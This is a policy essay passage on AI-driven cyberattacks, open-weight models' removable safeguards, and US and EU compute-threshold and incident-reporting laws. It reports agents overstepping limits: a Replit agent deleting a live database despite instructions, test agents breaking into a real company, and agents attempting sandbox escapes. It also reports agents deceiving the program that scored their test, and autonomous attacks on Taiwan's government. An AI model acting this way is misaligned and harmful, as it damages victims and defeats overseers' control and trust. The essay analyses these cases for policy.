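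Anthropic could detect the campaign because it controlled the service that the model ran on. The attackers would have avoided this risk by using a downloaded model.

AISI points out that once a developer has released an open-weight model, it can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and that people can remove the safeguards. CAISI warns that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can circumvent its safeguards, however well the model resists manipulative prompts. Attackers may not need to remove the safeguards. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, but this barely slowed the testers, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not block offensive hacking at all.

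The best-documented candidate for this kind of harm is an attack on Taiwan's government that became public in August 2026. The intruders compromised 85 government accounts and stole more than 2,500 personnel records over four days, according to TechRadar. They also reached the nuclear safety agency and seven energy companies. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* reports that Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed the attack on 13 August but did not blame a particular state. An investigation by the Israeli security company Dream found signs of a Chinese-language operator, but SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* says that neither Dream nor Taiwan has formally identified the attackers.

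CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* says that the hackers used open-source AI models. TechRadar counts eight such models, while Tenable describes two open-source agent programs that could coordinate up to eight agents. An open-source agent program can run on a closed model, so Tenable's description alone does not show that the models were open-weight. It is also unclear whether the attackers had removed any safeguards. If the usual account is right and the models were open-weight, the attackers caused serious harm with them within about a month of the Hugging Face attack.

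Open-weight models are also cheap, which matters to anyone who wants to attack many targets. AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker could therefore make about 45 attacks with the open model for the price of one with the older closed model, as long as the target was easy enough for both. Alder and Birch's example of 400 hospital attacks depends on similarly low prices.

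Accidents in ordinary use don't require an attacker or much skill. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted his live database even though he had told it not to change anything. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies. Lemkin later restored the data.

Replit's agent already had permission to change the database. Any model that can issue a delete command can do this kind of damage, so it makes no difference whether the leading developers are four months or four years ahead. Weaker models are not obviously less prone to it. In OpenAI's simulated office work, described earlier, the weakest version of GPT-5.6 caused unintended harm about as often as the strongest. These accidents probably happen wherever people give agents wide permissions, so mostly among customers.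 They tend to hurt the person running the agent, and a good backup limits the damage.

### When is a lead long enough for defenders?

One argument for worrying less about followers is that defenders have the stronger models first and can use them to fix flaws, as Pilz and colleagues suggested. AISI therefore calls the lag a "preparation time".

In February 2026, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 security flaws in Firefox, 14 of which Mozilla, the browser's developer, rated as high-severity. Anthropic reports that the next version delivered fixes to hundreds of millions of users. In April, after getting access to Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits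 both better models and better techniques for steering them and filtering their reports.

GLM-5.2 roughly matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's short hacking tasks in June. By then, Mozilla had fixed the flaws Opus 4.6 had found and several hundred others. A different model may find different flaws, but someone using GLM-5.2 on an up-to-date copy of Firefox in June would have had much less to find than in February. Four months seems to have been enough time for Mozilla to protect Firefox users who install updates.

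It was enough because Mozilla responds quickly and most copies of Firefox update themselves. The table shows how many copies of a system would still be vulnerable when the lead runs out if owners repaired half of the remaining vulnerable copies in each fixed period. The periods are invented, but a browser might resemble the top row and hospital equipment the bottom one.

| Time to repair half | After a 4-month lead | After 7 months | After 12 months |
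|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6% | 0.8% | 0.02% |
| 6 months | 63% | 45% | 25% |
| 24 months | 89% | 82% | 71% |

To cut the number of vulnerable copies to a tenth, defenders need a lead of a little over three months in the top row, 20 months in the middle row and more than six and a half years in the bottom row. The measured lags of four to seven months are long enough only for the top row. For the slowest systems, a one-year lead is little better than a four-month lead.

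WannaCry is the standard example of the danger of slow patching, because a fix for the flaw it used had been available for months when it struck. Guan and colleagues also point out that most real attacks rely on known flaws, unpatched systems and bad settings rather than newly discovered flaws. Even defenders with a stronger model remain exposed by a weak password until somebody changes it.

Repairs can even help attackers for a while, because a published fix shows where the flaw was. In Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Mythos Preview produced working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes. Epoch AI found that by October an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, could do something similar. It could turn fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. So the leading developers' lead over open models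 protects users against flaws that defenders have already repaired everywhere, but the time between publishing a fix and shipping it to users has become more dangerous. Software makers can shorten that time by shipping each fix as soon as they publish it.

The preparation time also starts only when defenders get the stronger model. If a developer uses a model internally for six months and tells nobody what it can do, nobody else can use those months to prepare. The leading developers have tried to deal with this. jyn, a software developer alarmed by how well a small version of GLM-5.3 can hack, credits Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak with finding and fixing flaws across the industry before open-weight models could exploit them. Both have since become paid products.

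Organisations outside such programmes have to defend themselves with whatever they can get. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* notes that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in its defence, so open-weight models help defenders as well as attackers. But Hugging Face employs many AI specialists. Attackers can switch to a new model within a week, which is faster than a hospital can rebuild its network.

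## Should safety rules single out the largest developers?

The European Union and three American states already impose special duties on developers whose models took a very large amount of compute to train. The American laws add heavier duties for developers with high revenue. These rules mostly don't cover people who only run someone else's model.

### The legal triggers

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, as Maldonado explains in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. The count is cumulative, and according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, it includes fine-tuning and the compute used to generate artificial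 training data.

California, New York and Illinois set the threshold ten times higher. They define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, and a frontier developer as anyone who has trained or started to train one. A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

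Every frontier developer must publish basic information about each new model and report "critical safety incidents". Only large frontier developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from internal use. The table draws on Mayer Brown (2025) for California, the amending bill from the New York State Assembly (2026), and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

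| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Independent audits | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Start | Already in force | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with safety plans and audits a year later |

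In all three states, a developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

New York's governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq. An earlier version specifically covered models made by distillation, one of the main ways that followers catch up, but Maldonado notes that the amendments removed that coverage.

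Only Illinois requires independent audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. The auditor checks whether a large developer has complied with the rules on safety plans and disclosure, and reviews its internal controls. The law does not require the auditor to test the model for dangerous capabilities.

According to CNA, as of mid-September 2026 there was no general federal duty to disclose dangerous AI behaviour, although members of Congress had proposed one.

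### An agent at a small firm

Suppose a New York company called Elm, with ten employees, downloads an open-weight model in February 2027 and sets it up as an agent to look for security flaws in its own website. The agent strays into a payroll company's network and copies the records of 5,000 people.

Elm has no duty to report this under any of the three state AI laws because it did not train a frontier model. A little fine-tuning probably wouldn't change that, since New York's definition depends on how much compute the developer itself has used.

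The model's developer has a duty only if the model took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and the break-in counts as a critical safety incident. An open-weight model can easily fall below that threshold. Epoch AI estimates, for example, that DeepSeek's R1 update of May 2025 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, a twenty-fifth of the American threshold and less than half of the European one.

The break-in fails the second test whatever the model. The New York State Assembly's text lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

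- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

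A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, which is far more harm than the theft of payroll records causes.

The payroll company has the clearest duty to report the break-in, provided it notices it. All 50 states require companies to notify people, and sometimes regulators, when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information. A publicly traded company must also disclose a break-in within four business days if it matters to investors. But the payroll company may never learn that an AI agent was responsible.

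The next table adds a worse version of the case, in which Elm's agent shuts down a hospital system and a patient dies.

| | Agent copies payroll records | Agent shuts down a hospital system and a patient dies |
|---|---|---|
| Elm | No duty under the state AI laws | No duty under the state AI laws |
| Model's developer, if training took more than 10²⁶ operations | No duty | Must report to New York within 72 hours of learning enough about it |
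| Model's developer, if training took less | No duty | No duty |
| Victim | Must notify the people affected | Must notify people if the breach exposed their data |

In the hospital case, if the model is below the threshold, there may be no requirement for anyone to report the death as an AI incident. Even if the model is above the threshold, if it is open-weight, its developer can't see what Elm does with its copy, so the 72-hour reporting period may never begin. When New York's governor signed the first version of the law, her memo mentioned reports on frontier models that unaffiliated parties had modified, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amended text has no clause about such reports.

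Elm could report voluntarily, since all three states must give the public a way to submit reports. But this channel, too, is for critical safety incidents, and New York's office does not have to review the public's reports. Illinois encourages reports about models below the threshold, but only from frontier developers.

The narrow definition also excuses the largest companies from reporting. Nobody has reported a death or injury from the attack on Hugging Face, and the damage appears to have been far below $1 billion. If New York's law had applied, probably only the clause on deception would have required OpenAI to report the attack. The agents mostly tried to deceive the program that scored their test, and lawyers could argue about whether that program was one of OpenAI's controls. So for incidents without injuries, the definition of an incident may matter more than which companies the law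 covers.

### Compute as a first filter

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends thresholds as the first of two stages. Regulators would have every model above the threshold tested for dangerous capabilities, and would restrict a model only if the tests found any. If a generation of models turned out to be harmless, regulators could raise the threshold.

Suppose that 1,000 new models appear in a year, 20 of them exceed the threshold, and a thorough test costs $100,000. Testing every model would cost $100 million, while testing only the 20 would cost $2 million. If ten of the 1,000 models can break into hospital networks and eight of those exceed the threshold, testing only the 20 would find 80 percent of the dangerous models for 2 percent of the cost.

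Compute also has practical advantages as a filter. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that developers can estimate it before training and regulators can verify it afterwards. Nobody knows how many users a model will have, or what damage it will do, until after its release. Transformer adds that testing every model would hurt start-ups most.

There is a good case for singling out the largest developers if the purpose is to find a dangerous capability when it first appears. The case depends on the claim that such capabilities appear first at the leading developers, which is well supported for general-purpose models. Toner and Fist reached a similar view in 2023 and suggested a register of large models as a start. They also warned that companies would find creative ways to count their compute, much as people split bank transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting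 threshold.

The filter covers a smaller share of the models with a dangerous capability as that capability spreads. If 40 models can break into hospital networks two years later and only 16 of them are above the line, the filter covers 40 percent. Better software alone can give models below the line the same capability. If it cuts the necessary compute three- to tenfold a year, a capability that first took 10²⁷ operations needs only 10²⁶ after roughly one to two years.

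Maldonado, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, objects that the existing thresholds have "no strong technical basis". The threshold of 10²⁶ operations of training compute comes from a 2023 executive order, issued before any model on the market had reached it. Grok 3 was the first to pass it, in February 2025. Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A rule meant for a handful of models would soon cover hundreds, but it could still exclude a small model with the same abilities.

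Maldonado is right that the compute threshold is arbitrary, but that is a better reason to update it than to abandon it. She wants a definition based on dangerous capabilities, which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would revise regularly. That would be closer to what lawmakers care about, but someone would have to test a model before knowing whether the rule applied to it. Compute could still determine which models to test first.

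Regulators updating the threshold should raise it as the largest models grow if they want to catch new capabilities, but lower it as training gets cheaper if they want to prevent harm from older ones. Transformer acknowledges this difficulty but does not resolve it.

The EU's rebuttal process has the same problem, because a developer can seek an exemption by arguing that its model is well behind the best, even if the model can do what alarmed people about the best one a year earlier. That exemption makes much more sense if the law targets the first developers to reach a dangerous capability than if it targets those that cause harm.

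### Rules for companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) would apply safety rules to a whole company once its annual spending on AI research or compute passed a set amount. They expected such rules to matter for roughly five to ten American firms.

Part of their case is that training compute is getting hard to define. Regulators would need clear rules on whether to count the work lost when a training run fails and restarts, and how to treat a model that keeps learning while customers use it. They would also need a rule for cases where a model above the threshold invents a better design and the developer uses that design to train a second model below the threshold. Different states could set different rules.

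They also point to models that a compute threshold would probably have missed. OpenAI's o1-mini, from 2024, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A rule that applied to OpenAI as a company would have covered it automatically.

The incidents of 2026 strengthen the case for this proposal, made a year earlier. In the Hugging Face attack, much of the danger came from how OpenAI ran its agents, and a threshold on training compute doesn't count the compute used to run them. A threshold on the company's total spending on compute would include it, so it fits the claim about incidents better. A company-wide rule could also cover matters that aren't specific to one model, such as isolating test environments or protecting secret training methods.

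The American states have adopted a partial version of this idea with their revenue test, but revenue is a poor substitute for spending. A start-up could raise billions from investors, train one of the world's best models and escape the heavier duties because it has little revenue. The rules also apply only to companies that have trained a frontier model, so a firm that runs other people's models on a huge scale may not be covered at all.

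Rules that single out the largest developers also leave a gap for contractors. Irregular ran the tests in five of the 15 confirmed incidents, and a firm like that could be far too small to meet any spending threshold. A rule for developers would have to make them responsible for work they hire others to do. Illinois partly does this by requiring auditors to consider how contractors carry out a developer's safety duties.

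Rules that apply only to the largest developers would not directly cover Trajectory Labs or the researcher whose tool broke into WorkOS. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose company-based rules for risks at the frontier, but accept that other harms may need other laws.

### Reports from everyone who runs agents

In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that compute thresholds cannot account for agents. They would judge risk by how autonomous a system is, where people use it and what tools it has. They also want reports from the whole supply chain, because the developer of an open-weight model cannot see what happens to the copies.

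Their best evidence is that by early 2026, people had deployed or downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools, and about half of the downloaded ones were for use in unconstrained environments. They also rely on the Toronto worm, which they consider more worrying than the OpenAI incident. That overstates the worm's danger, since it never left its test network, whereas OpenAI's agents broke into a real company. But the worm's model was small enough to fall below any compute threshold.

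Elm would clearly fall under criteria like these because its agent worked on its own, could run hacking tools and was connected to outside networks. The model's training compute would be irrelevant.

A reporting duty for the whole supply chain would also let investigators combine what different parties know. In the October case, Epoch AI had the record of the agents' requests and Trajectory Labs had the transcripts. If both had been required to report to the same office, that office could have matched the two accounts even if Trajectory Labs had never contacted Epoch AI.

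The duty to report should depend on what happened, for example an agent entering an outsider's system without permission, and not on whether someone was using an agent. Otherwise there could be far too many reports. Meta's agent system Muse reached more than four million users soon after its release in September. If each user started one run a day, the invented rates used earlier for ordinary runs (1.5 attempts to leave a sandbox and 0.15 serious incidents per 100,000 runs) would give 60 attempts and six serious incidents a day. An agency could probably handle six reports a day, but it would learn little from a large number of minor ones.

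A duty to report also burdens a firm much less than a duty to test, because it requires almost no work until something goes wrong. Transformer's worry about start-ups is a good reason not to make Elm test every model for dangerous capabilities before using it, but a weak reason to excuse Elm from reporting that its agent has broken into a payroll company.

Compliance is less certain. Criminals will not report their own break-ins, so the authorities would still depend on victims to report misuse. Careless firms might not notice incidents at all. New York's law rewards this carelessness to some extent, because the 72-hour reporting period begins only once a developer has learned enough to believe that an incident occurred, and a company that never searches its records may never reach that point. Matias and Zhang similarly think the law gives some actors a reason to avoid reporting, and they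 want to make reporting less burdensome. They also call for common standards, without which reports from different companies would be as hard to compare as OpenAI's and Anthropic's counts are now.

### Who should have which duties?

The claim that the most dangerous capabilities appear first at the leading developers is a good reason to require the largest developers to test their models before extensive internal use as well as before release. The claim that the most dangerous incidents appear there first supports close supervision of their tests and training runs. The evidence for this second claim is weaker, but a company running thousands of agents at once can have accidents that a small firm can't, and it can afford the supervision.

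Neither claim justifies leaving other developers unobserved. Four of the 15 confirmed incidents happened outside the leading developers and their contractors, and open-weight models match the leaders' hacking skills after roughly half a year. If regulators hear only from the largest companies, they will keep finding incidents mainly there, whatever happens elsewhere. California's lawmakers acknowledged in their law's findings, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in future and that more legislation may then be necessary.

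The new incident reports will do little to settle the dispute in public. New York and Illinois exempt them from their freedom of information laws and will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2028 and 2029, so outsiders won't see which companies had the incidents. Publishing the reports could reveal security flaws or trade secrets, and companies may be more open if they expect confidentiality. But a state could publish separate totals for large developers, smaller developers and firms that only run models, without naming any company.

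Secrecy is a bigger problem for warnings, because defenders can't use a leading developer's head start if they don't know what is coming. Under New York's law, large developers will report to the state every three months, or on another agreed schedule, summarizing the catastrophic risks from internal use. The state may share these summaries with other government bodies, but the law does not require it to warn hospitals or software makers.
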